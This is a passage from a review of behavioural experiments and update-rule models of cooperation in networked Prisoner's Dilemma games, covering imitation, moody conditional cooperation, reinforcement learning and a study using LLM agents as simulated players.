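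Such a high figure is possible without any imitation. With only two actions, many matches happen by chance, and the best earner is nearly always a defector, so anybody who defects appears to have copied the best earner. Suppose a player never looks at the neighbours and defects at random in three rounds out of four. If the best earner is a defector 95 per cent of the time, the player's choices match with probability

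0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725

To find out how much matching was coincidence, Grujić and colleagues kept each participant's sequence of choices but moved the participants to random positions on the lattice. These new neighbours had never seen each other, so any match between them was accidental. The match rate in the real arrangement was not significantly higher than in a thousand such shuffles. In the questionnaires, no participant claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

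Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, repeated the test on the German data. About 75 per cent of choices matched, and this share rose during the game almost exactly in step with defection. The match rate was slightly but statistically significantly higher than in the shuffled data, both with fixed neighbours (p = 0.001) and with changing ones (p = 0.028), so the German students may have imitated a little.

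This also changes the meaning of the 62 per cent that Zheng and colleagues cite in favour of imitation. The figure comes from Traulsen and colleagues and applies only to the start of their experiment. To reproduce the data, they assumed that 76 per cent of the first choices were random and that half of these matched imitation by chance, which leaves 24 per cent for actual imitation.

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) later compared the German and Madrid data with a third experiment from Zaragoza. Between 63 and 76 per cent of choices matched unconditional imitation, and shuffling gave similar results in all three experiments. The test cannot rule out that a few people imitate. However, unconditional imitation protects clusters of cooperators only if players follow it without exception, and a match rate of 76 per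 cent is too low for that, even if none of the matches were coincidental.

### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues found a pattern in the Madrid data that does not involve payoffs. How likely people were to cooperate depended on how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and also on what they themselves had done. They called this moody conditional cooperation:

- After cooperating, a player is more likely to cooperate again if more neighbours cooperated.
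- After defecting, a player is unlikely to cooperate, and the neighbours' cooperation makes no difference or lowers the chance slightly.

In the last part of the Madrid experiment, participants who had just cooperated did so again more than half the time if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated.

Not everybody behaved like this. Grujić and colleagues counted people as mostly cooperating or mostly defecting if they did so more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did:

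| Participants in Madrid | Fixed neighbours, first time | Changing neighbours | Fixed neighbours, second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperate | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Always or mostly defect | 41 | 74 | 69 |

The later experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts in Brussels allows a more precise estimate for a four-neighbour lattice. Their regression gives the probability of cooperating as

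0.22 + 0.35 (if the player has just cooperated) + 0.027 × (number of cooperating neighbours)

and subtracts 0.04 if players can see what their neighbours earn. Without that information, somebody who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.57 if no neighbour cooperated and 0.68 if all four did. After defecting, the probabilities are 0.22 and 0.33. The formula uses the same slope in both cases, so it cannot show that people respond to their neighbours differently after defecting. It does show that a player's own last action matters about three times as much as the difference between no cooperating neighbours and four.

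Part of this apparent mood may only reflect differences between people. Suppose half of the players cooperate in 60 per cent of rounds and the other half in 10 per cent, choosing at random. Somebody who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half, so cooperation follows cooperation 53 per cent of the time but follows defection only 25 per cent of the time, even though nobody has moods or pays attention to neighbours. Shuffling can't remove this effect, because it keeps each person's sequence of choices intact. But in the Madrid data, the pattern remained when Grujić and colleagues left out the people who nearly always did the same thing.

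The influence of neighbours is easier to establish, since it disappears when positions are shuffled. But different update rules could produce it. Vilone and colleagues found much the same pattern with simulated players who copied a random neighbour 30 per cent of the time and the best earner otherwise, as long as the population had not yet settled. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) points out that people who defect to protect themselves from one exploitative neighbour look just like people in a defecting mood, because participants have to use the same action against every neighbour. It suggests letting participants sit out the game with particular neighbours.

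The Madrid data suggest that the moody pattern is a form of reciprocity. When neighbours changed every round, so that rewarding or punishing them was pointless, people who had just cooperated became less likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. But the 2012 analysis of the German data found the moody pattern whether or not neighbours changed. The Madrid participants had played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours before their neighbours began to change, while the German groups with changing neighbours had not. People may therefore start with a habit of responding to cooperation and drop it only after learning when it is useful.

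### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

In the German, Madrid and Zaragoza experiments, participants could see both what their neighbours did and what they earned. Because the two go together, we cannot tell from those data which one people responded to. Grujić and Lenaerts separated them in the Brussels experiment, with 144 people, mostly students, in nine sessions on a four-by-four lattice. In five sessions, participants saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and in four they saw only the actions. They played 50 rounds with payoffs equivalent to T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

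Their regression gives the following chances of switching, depending on how much more the neighbours earned. Mutual cooperation with one neighbour was worth 5 points and mutual defection 1.

| Neighbours' lead in points | Chance of switching, earnings hidden | Chance of switching, earnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

People who could see the earnings responded more strongly to them, at a level corresponding to a K of about 4, close to the German estimate. Since defectors earned more, this mostly meant that people copied defection or kept defecting. Their behaviour also became more uniform over time, which did not happen in the sessions where earnings were hidden.

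Participants in the hidden-earnings column could not compare payoffs, but they also switched more often when their neighbours had earned more. For example, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns much less than they do, and may stop cooperating out of disappointment without knowing what they earn. The slope with hidden earnings is about two fifths of the slope with visible earnings, so a curve like the one Traulsen and colleagues fitted probably overstates how much people copy success.

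Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten rounds in both versions. Participants' cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.60). A second regression, on single decisions, did show a significant difference, with estimated cooperation halfway through the game at about 40 per cent when earnings were hidden and 33 per cent when they were visible. But this regression overstates the certainty of the difference because it treats 7,200 decisions as independent, although they came from 144 people in nine groups who influenced each other. The same problem affects the analysis of switching.

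Grujić and Lenaerts mention another possible explanation, that people react more emotionally when they can see a gap in earnings, without reasoning that the neighbour's action is better. Their result differs from an earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, who showed some participants each neighbour's payoff and others only the average payoffs of nearby cooperators and defectors. Both groups behaved the same way, but participants who saw only the averages could still tell which action was more successful.

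### A lattice and a network with hubs

Many imitation models predict that networks with hubs help cooperation more than lattices do. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragon. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs were the same as in the Madrid experiment. The pupils played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with neighbours who changed every round. After each round, they saw their neighbours' choices and earnings per link.

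Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks. It began at about 60 per cent, dropped quickly to 40 and then slowly to 30. It was already low when the neighbours began to change. The distribution of cooperation across individuals was also statistically indistinguishable between the networks. Pupils with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than those with few, although there were too few hubs for a precise comparison.

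The moody pattern appeared on both networks, but the largest payoff difference pupils saw around them did not predict whether they would cooperate. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that people respond to their neighbours' actions and ignore their payoffs, which would explain why the hubs made no difference. However, the screens showed earnings per link, so a pupil who wanted to copy the highest total earner would not have seen a hub's advantage.

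The slow decline from 40 to 30 per cent seems to come from pupils who gradually gave up on cooperation, since the number who rarely cooperated grew throughout the experiment. In Madrid, Grujić and colleagues had looked for a similar change by comparing the first and last 20 rounds, but participants who had just cooperated responded to their neighbours in much the same way in both periods.

### Fixed networks that sustained cooperation

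In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued that most earlier experiments had used games in which theory does not predict cooperation. Under death-birth updating, the theory they used, cooperation requires b/c to exceed the number of neighbours k. The German experiment did not meet this condition, since b/c was 3 and k was 4.

Their first experiment met the condition by a wide margin. In 13 sessions, 109 participants at Yale played 50 rounds on a ring with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation remained high, with no significant decline, when neighbours stayed the same, but fell when positions changed every round. In the second half of the game, it was significantly lower with changing positions than with fixed neighbours (p = 0.039).

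For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, in sessions of about 24. They combined two, four or six neighbours with b/c values of 2, 4 or 6, and ran each combination four times for 15 rounds. As in the first experiment, players saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. Cooperation levelled off after the first few rounds in the three combinations where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, but kept falling in the other six.

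Cooperators also formed clusters in these three combinations, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Changing the neighbours every round prevented both the clusters and the stable cooperation. The difference remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, so the result did not depend on b/c alone.

Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1 per cent when it did not. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation at about the same rate in both cases, 17.4 and 15.7 per cent respectively.

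### What separates the results?

Two of the experiments in which cooperation fell did satisfy the condition. For games without a simple cost and benefit, Rand and colleagues use an equivalent ratio, which is (1 + T − S)/(T − S − 1) on the common scale.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Ratio above the number of neighbours? | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | 4 | No | Falls from 70% to about 15% |
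| Madrid | 5.67 | 8 | No | Falls to about 20% |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | Falls to about 30% |
| Zaragoza, network with hubs | 5.67 | 3.1 on average | Yes | Falls to about 30% |
| Brussels | 5 | 4 | Yes | Falls to between 30 and 40% |
| Yale | 6 | 2 | Yes | Stays high |
| Online, three combinations | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes | Levels off |
| Online, six combinations | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | No | Keeps falling |

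Rand and colleagues object that the Zaragoza experiment used each network only once and so provides just two independent observations, and that pupils may experiment more than adults. Neither objection applies to the later Brussels experiment, which had nine groups of mostly university students. Grujić and Lenaerts had expected cooperation of 45 to 60 per cent there, and conclude that the condition may need revision.

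Spontaneous switching could reconcile the results. It breaks up clusters, so the ratio has to exceed k by a larger margin when people switch more often. Rand and colleagues calculate that if 5.1 per cent of choices are spontaneous, the ratio must be above 3.35 with two neighbours and above 4.99 with four. The Brussels game, with a ratio of 5, is barely above the second limit. Slightly more switching would raise that limit above 5, and the German students switched far more often than that. At Yale, the ratio was 6 and the limit about 3.35, so people could switch quite often without pushing the limit above the ratio.

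However, people switched less often when cooperation succeeded. Rand and colleagues suggest that the German students switched so often because they correctly judged the game unfavourable to cooperation. If so, frequent switching is partly a result of failing cooperation as well as a cause, and the adjusted condition can't predict the outcome until the experiment has measured the switching rate.

Reciprocity is another possible explanation. People, like the Q-learners on lattices, choose one action for all their neighbours, so the more neighbours they have, the less precisely they can reward or punish each one. In two of Rand and colleagues' three successful online combinations, and in the Yale experiment, each person had only two neighbours. The evidence for larger neighbourhoods consists of four 15-round online sessions with four neighbours and b/c = 6.

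Comparing fixed with changing neighbours can't show whether reciprocity or clustering sustains cooperation, because changing neighbours removes both. Rand and colleagues reply that people also met the same neighbours repeatedly in the experiments where cooperation fell. But most of those games had lower benefits or more neighbours, which makes reciprocity as well as clustering harder to sustain.

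Rand and colleagues also mention a simpler rule that leads to the same condition. People might cooperate, without copying anyone, as long as they do no worse than if everybody defected. If b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough for this, because the cooperator receives b and pays kc. The other experiments are evidence against this rule as a general explanation, because one cooperating neighbour was also enough in Madrid, Zaragoza and Brussels, and cooperation fell in all three.

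Repeating the Yale experiment with hidden earnings would help show whether cooperation depends on copying successful neighbours or on reciprocity. Cooperation should decline if it depends on copying, but hiding the earnings should make little difference if it depends on reciprocity.

### When people can move or choose partners

In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move away from defectors. Groups of twenty participants occupied an 8 × 8 grid and played the flatmates' game with their neighbours. In each round, participants chose an action and could then move to an adjacent empty cell. They saw each neighbour's action but not that neighbour's earnings.

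Cooperation still fell, from about 40 to about 20 per cent. Small clusters of cooperators formed, but within a few rounds those at the edge moved away or began to defect. Participants who cooperated between 10 and 50 per cent of the time showed the moody pattern, although they never saw their neighbours' earnings. Moving may also have made the game less favourable to cooperation, because the average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about four as people gathered, while b/c stayed at 3.

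Cooperation does better when people can choose their partners directly. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let participants break links and form new ones. Cooperation stayed high when participants could do this often, but failed when they could do it only rarely. People dropped defectors and linked to cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

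People also respond differently to their neighbours when they can change partners. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that defection still spread between neighbours in changing networks, but whether people switched to cooperation no longer depended on what their neighbours did. They suggest that people in these networks cooperate to attract new partners, which can be worthwhile even when most of their current neighbours defect.

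## Which update rules reproduce what people do?

The experiments give four things that an update rule should reproduce:

- Cooperation usually starts between 50 and 70 per cent and falls to between 15 and 40 per cent.
- Lattices, networks with hubs and constantly changing neighbours mostly lead to similar levels. The exceptions are a few games with high benefits and few neighbours, in which fixed networks sustained cooperation.
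- A person's next choice depends on their own last action and, mainly after cooperating, on how many neighbours cooperated.
- Some people cooperate much more often than others.

A rule can get the level and the decline right and still be wrong about the next choice. Take two large populations in which everybody has four neighbours who change every round. In the first, players who have just defected cooperate with probability 0.15. Players who have just cooperated do so again with probability 0.45 + 0.4x, where x is the share of their neighbours who cooperated. If 60 per cent cooperate at the start, the share falls to 47, 38, 32 and 29 per cent over the next four rounds and settles at 25 per cent. In the second population, everybody chooses at random, with a probability of cooperating that follows exactly the same path. A graph of total cooperation would be identical for the two, but once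 the share has settled, their next choices look quite different:

| Last action | Cooperating neighbours | Chance of cooperating, moody players | Chance of cooperating, random players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | Any number | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Cooperated | 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Cooperated | 4 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The difference matters when conditions change. For example, if an experimenter paid everybody to cooperate for one round, 85 per cent of the moody players would cooperate in the next round, but only 25 per cent of the random players would.

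Grujić and colleagues fitted three rules to the German data and then simulated them with the fitted parameters: unconditional imitation with some random choices, a version of the Fermi rule with some random choices, and moody conditional cooperation. None of the rules led to more cooperation with fixed neighbours than with changing ones, even on much larger lattices, which matches the experimental result.

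Imitation also reproduced the level of cooperation well, but only because some choices were random, since the highest earner a player could copy was nearly always a defector. If 30 per cent of choices are random and half of those are cooperative, 15 per cent of players cooperate, about the same share as at the end of the German experiment. Players who follow this rule cooperate with probability 0.15 whatever they did last, whereas the students' choices depended strongly on their own last action.

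Even a player's next choice may not identify the update rule. In Grujić and Lenaerts's Brussels experiment, the moody pattern appeared whether or not participants saw their neighbours' earnings, although those who saw them responded more strongly to payoff differences.

### Moody players who revise their habits

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked which update rule could sustain moody conditional cooperation. They gave each player three numbers, p, q and r. A player who has just defected cooperates with probability q, and one who has just cooperated does so again with probability px + r, where x is the fraction of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. The update rule changes these three numbers instead of a single action. An imitator copies all three from a neighbour. A best responder shifts them by 0.01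 if that would have earned a higher payoff against the neighbours' last actions.

In the simulations, 1,000 players with about ten neighbours each played the flatmates' game (T = 1.5, S = −0.5) on a lattice, on a scale-free network and in a well-mixed population. The three numbers started at random values. Cimini and Sánchez then looked at the final level of cooperation, whether the numbers settled on the same values in every run, and whether the network made a difference.

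| Rule | Final cooperation | Do the three numbers settle? | Does the network matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation based on payoffs | Often none, especially in the well-mixed population | No, except q and r under unconditional imitation on lattices | Yes |
| Voter model | Close to the initial level on average | No | No |
| Best response | None | q and r fall to 0 | No |
| Reinforcement learning, A = 0.5 | About 30% | Yes, at values compatible with the Madrid and Zaragoza data | No |

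Under imitation, usually only one set of numbers survived in each run, and the set differed between runs. This variation is hard to reconcile with experiments in several countries, which found much the same pattern as each other. Best responders keep reducing their chance of cooperating because defecting always earns more in this game.

The reinforcement learners used the Bush–Mosteller model, with a learning rate of 0.1. For example, if a player with q = 0.4 defects twice in a row and no neighbour cooperates the second time, the player earns 0, which is 0.5 below the aspiration of 0.5. The player then moves q towards 1 by 0.1 × 0.5 of the remaining distance, to 0.43. If half of the neighbours cooperate instead, the player earns 0.75 per neighbour, which is above the aspiration, and lowers q to 0.39. Mutual defection therefore makes players more likely to cooperate, which keeps cooperation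 from dying out.

The result held under several changes. When 20 or 40 per cent of the players always defected, total cooperation fell to 25 or 20 per cent respectively, so the learners still cooperated a little over 30 per cent of the time. Their three numbers settled at the same values. When aspirations adapted to past payoffs, they stayed between 0 and 1 on average, and about 20 per cent of players cooperated.

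Cimini and Sánchez also tested a combined rule. At each revision, players made three quarters of the change prescribed by reinforcement learning plus one quarter of the change prescribed by best response. Cooperation ended up between the levels the two rules produced separately, and the three numbers still settled, though q and r were lower than under learning alone. The combined rule remained compatible with the experiments only while learning had more than half of the weight. So players can pay some attention to expected payoffs and still behave roughly as people do, at least if they also learn from experience. Cimini and Sánchez did not test a similar combination with imitation.

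### Was the pattern built in?

Reinforcement learning may have done well in this comparison partly because of how Cimini and Sánchez set it up. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, object that Cimini and Sánchez's players could hardly have learned anything but moody conditional cooperation. Whenever a player adjusts p and r, both move the same fraction of the way towards 0 or towards 1, so the gap between them shrinks and they end up equal. The chance of repeating cooperation is then p(1 + x), which increases with the neighbours' cooperation unless p is 0. Every outcome other than full defection therefore looks like moody conditional cooperation.

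The formula also implies that, if p and r are equal, players who have just cooperated are twice as likely to cooperate again when all of their neighbours cooperated as when none did. Cimini and Sánchez did not test this. With earnings hidden, the Brussels regression gives probabilities of 0.68 and 0.57 for these two cases, a ratio of about 1.2, although its single slope may understate the effect.

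Requiring an update rule to make cooperation independent of the network would fit the experiments in Madrid, Germany and Zaragoza, but not the one at Yale, where cooperation lasted only when neighbours stayed the same. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports that Bush–Mosteller learners can reproduce both results. In its simulations, a fixed network helped cooperation only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was large relative to the number of neighbours.

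### Conditional cooperation without looking at anybody

Ezaki and colleagues wanted to see whether the moody pattern could arise among players who have no conditional rule at all. Their players don't observe what the neighbours do. Each has a single intended probability of cooperating, p, and changes it after every round in two steps:

1. Compare the average payoff per neighbour with the aspiration A, and calculate the stimulus s = tanh(β(payoff − A)). This is positive after a satisfying payoff and negative after a disappointing one, and always lies between −1 and 1.
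2. If s is positive, move p towards the action just taken, by a fraction s of the remaining distance. If s is negative, move p away from that action in the same way.

For example, a satisfied cooperator raises p to p + (1 − p)s, and a satisfied defector lowers it to p − ps. After each decision, the player has a 20 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake.

In the simulations, 100 players used this rule for 25 rounds on a four-neighbour lattice. On the common scale, T was 2 and S was −0.5. The following probabilities are for a player who starts from p = 0.5, with A = −0.25 and β = 0.8, and they include the mistakes:

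| Cooperating neighbours | Chance of cooperating next, after cooperating | Chance of cooperating next, after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

When more neighbours cooperate, a player earns a higher payoff, which reinforces whatever the player has just done. Cooperators then become more cooperative and defectors less so. Across a population, most players who have just defected already have a low probability of cooperating (p), so it has less room to fall and their curve is flatter. Players who have just cooperated tend to have a higher p, which raises their curve. Together, these effects produce the moody pattern.

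The pattern depends on the aspiration, A. It appeared reliably when A was between S and 0 and β was above about 0.5, meaning that players responded fairly strongly to payoffs. Such players are content with mutual defection and disappointed only after cooperating among defectors. When A was 0.5, mutual defection was disappointing too, and players whose neighbours had all defected were more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, which is the opposite of what people do. When A was well below S, every outcome was satisfying and the pattern mostly disappeared.

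This contradicts Cimini and Sánchez, whose learners needed an aspiration between 0 and 1. They called any aspiration below the payoff for mutual defection questionable. The two models apply the aspiration to different things, since learners in one adjust a conditional habit and learners in the other adjust a plain probability of cooperating. Neither study measured people's aspirations.

Ezaki and colleagues fitted straight lines to the simulated choices and checked their directions against the experiments. After a player cooperated, the chance of cooperating again rose with the number of cooperating neighbours. After a player defected, the line started lower and stayed flat or fell slightly. The moody pattern was much the same on random networks, in groups of five and when up to half of the players always defected. Total cooperation fell for about 20 rounds and then levelled off. Ezaki and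 colleagues did not calculate how closely the simulated probabilities matched those in any particular experiment.

The mistakes also help explain the level of cooperation. A player whose intended probability of cooperating has dropped to 0 still cooperates by mistake in 20 per cent of rounds, the same level at which cooperation settled in Madrid. But Ezaki and colleagues report that changing the error rate had little effect on the level of cooperation, so mistakes may not be the whole explanation.

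More detailed data could help to choose between learning models. Zhao and colleagues describe reinforcement learners that cooperate more as more of their neighbours cooperate, but defect when nearly all of them do. In the table above, the probability of cooperating keeps rising instead.

### Fitting rules to individual choices

Predicting what a particular person will do next is harder than matching a pattern in simulation. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) attempted this in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, with 200 students at Hokkaido University. The students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four for 20 rounds, either with the same partners throughout or with new ones every round. The payoffs were T = 2 and S = −1, with b/c = 2. After each round, the students saw everybody's decisions and earnings.

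Horita and colleagues fitted four rules by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The rules were conditional cooperation, its moody form, the Bush–Mosteller model, and the Roth–Erev model, in which a player keeps a score for each action based on what that action has earned. The likelihoods imply the following typical probabilities (geometric means) for the choice a student actually made, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

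| Rule | Same partners | New partners every round |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Bush–Mosteller learning | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Roth–Erev learning | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The learning models did best, even after a correction for the number of parameters. But none of the rules predicted individual choices very well, and when partners stayed the same, the learning models' lead over moody conditional cooperation was small. In a public goods game with fixed partners, the moody rule fitted best.

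Part of the learning models' lead may come from capturing individual students' habits rather than their responses to payoffs. Horita and colleagues gave all the students in a treatment the same parameters. The moody rule uses only the previous round, so it treats a habitual cooperator who defects once like anyone else who has just defected. A learning model carries p or the scores over from earlier rounds, so it can pick up such habits. The comparison would be fairer if each student had their own baseline under the moody rule.

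The estimated aspiration supports this suspicion, because it was below the lowest payoff in the game. According to the fitted model, every outcome satisfied the students, so they always became more likely to repeat their last action, and more so when the payoff was higher. This aspiration lies outside the range that Ezaki and colleagues found necessary for the moody pattern, but the Hokkaido pattern was different. With fixed partners, students cooperated more after others had cooperated, even if they themselves had just defected. Simulations of the fitted learning models reproduced this.

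### Matching the totals with the wrong behaviour

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the Zaragoza experiment with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, in place of the pupils. They tried nine models on the lattice and continued with the one whose average cooperation was closest to the pupils', a version of Meta's Llama 4. As in the original, cooperation dropped early, levelled off and was similar on the lattice and on the network with hubs. Because they chose the model for its average, its similar level of cooperation is weak evidence that it behaves like a person.

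On the lattice, the agents cooperated 29 per cent of the time and the pupils 37 per cent. Individual cooperation rates varied much less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.17 among the pupils. Identical players who cooperated at random 29 per cent of the time would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 over 51 rounds, so the agents differed from one another little more than chance would produce. The agents' probability of cooperating again after cooperating also typically differed from the pupils' by about 0.4. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced this error to about 0.26.

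### Has anybody fitted imitation and expectation together?

Nobody appears to have used individual choices in a social dilemma on a network to fit a rule that combines imitation with expected payoffs. The closest studies either look for separate types of people or use a different kind of game.

Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2018), in *Learning in network games*, looked for different types of learner among participants who played 20 rounds in eight-person networks. Each participant had four actions, and payoffs generally rewarded acting differently from one's neighbours, as in the snowdrift game. In some treatments, participants had to request any information they wanted between rounds. These requests help identify a participant's type because reinforcement learning, best response and imitation each need different information.

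Kovářík and colleagues used participants' information requests and choices to estimate how many people followed each rule. Reinforcement learning and myopic best response described most participants, and there was almost no imitation. People with one neighbour used best response more often, while those with more neighbours tended towards reinforcement learning, perhaps because keeping track of several neighbours is harder. Estimates from choices alone were misleading because they attributed rules to participants who had never looked up the information those rules require.

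These results reflect differences between people more than individuals combining rules. Fewer than 15 per cent of participants kept requesting information that suited both reinforcement learning and rules based on beliefs about others, such as best response. The game may have discouraged imitation, since copying a neighbour is often a mistake when it pays to be different. However, reinforcement learning and belief-based rules were also the most important in additional treatments with a coordination game, where copying makes more sense.

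Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2021), in *Multiple behavioral rules in Cournot oligopolies*, come closer to a mixed rule by proposing that the same person sometimes imitates successful competitors and sometimes gives the best reply. Their participants acted as firms choosing how much to produce, without a network. The two rules can agree or differ in the four-firm market described earlier, where the price is 90 minus total output. If a firm produces 10 units and its three rivals produce 15 each, the rivals earn more, so imitation leads the firm to produce 15, which is also the best reply. If the firm produces 15 and its rivals produce 18 each, imitation leads it to produce 18, but the best reply is 12.

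If people use both imitation and expected payoffs, the time they take to decide should depend on whether the two rules agree. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel confirmed their predictions about response times and conclude that individuals do use more than one rule. This is the most direct evidence that one person can combine imitation with expected payoffs, but it may not hold when people play a prisoner's dilemma with neighbours. Kirchkamp and Nagel, in *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, estimated a learning model for that game and found that naive imitation may be negligible.

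The prisoner's dilemma is also a poor game for distinguishing imitation from best response, because best responders always defect and imitators mostly copy defectors. Almost any mix of the two rules could therefore fit the data. The stag hunt would work better. In the earlier example with T = 0.5 and S = −0.4, a defector on a straight border switches to cooperation under unconditional imitation but not under best response. An experiment that recorded many such choices, and whether participants had looked up their neighbours' earnings, could estimate how often each person uses each rule.
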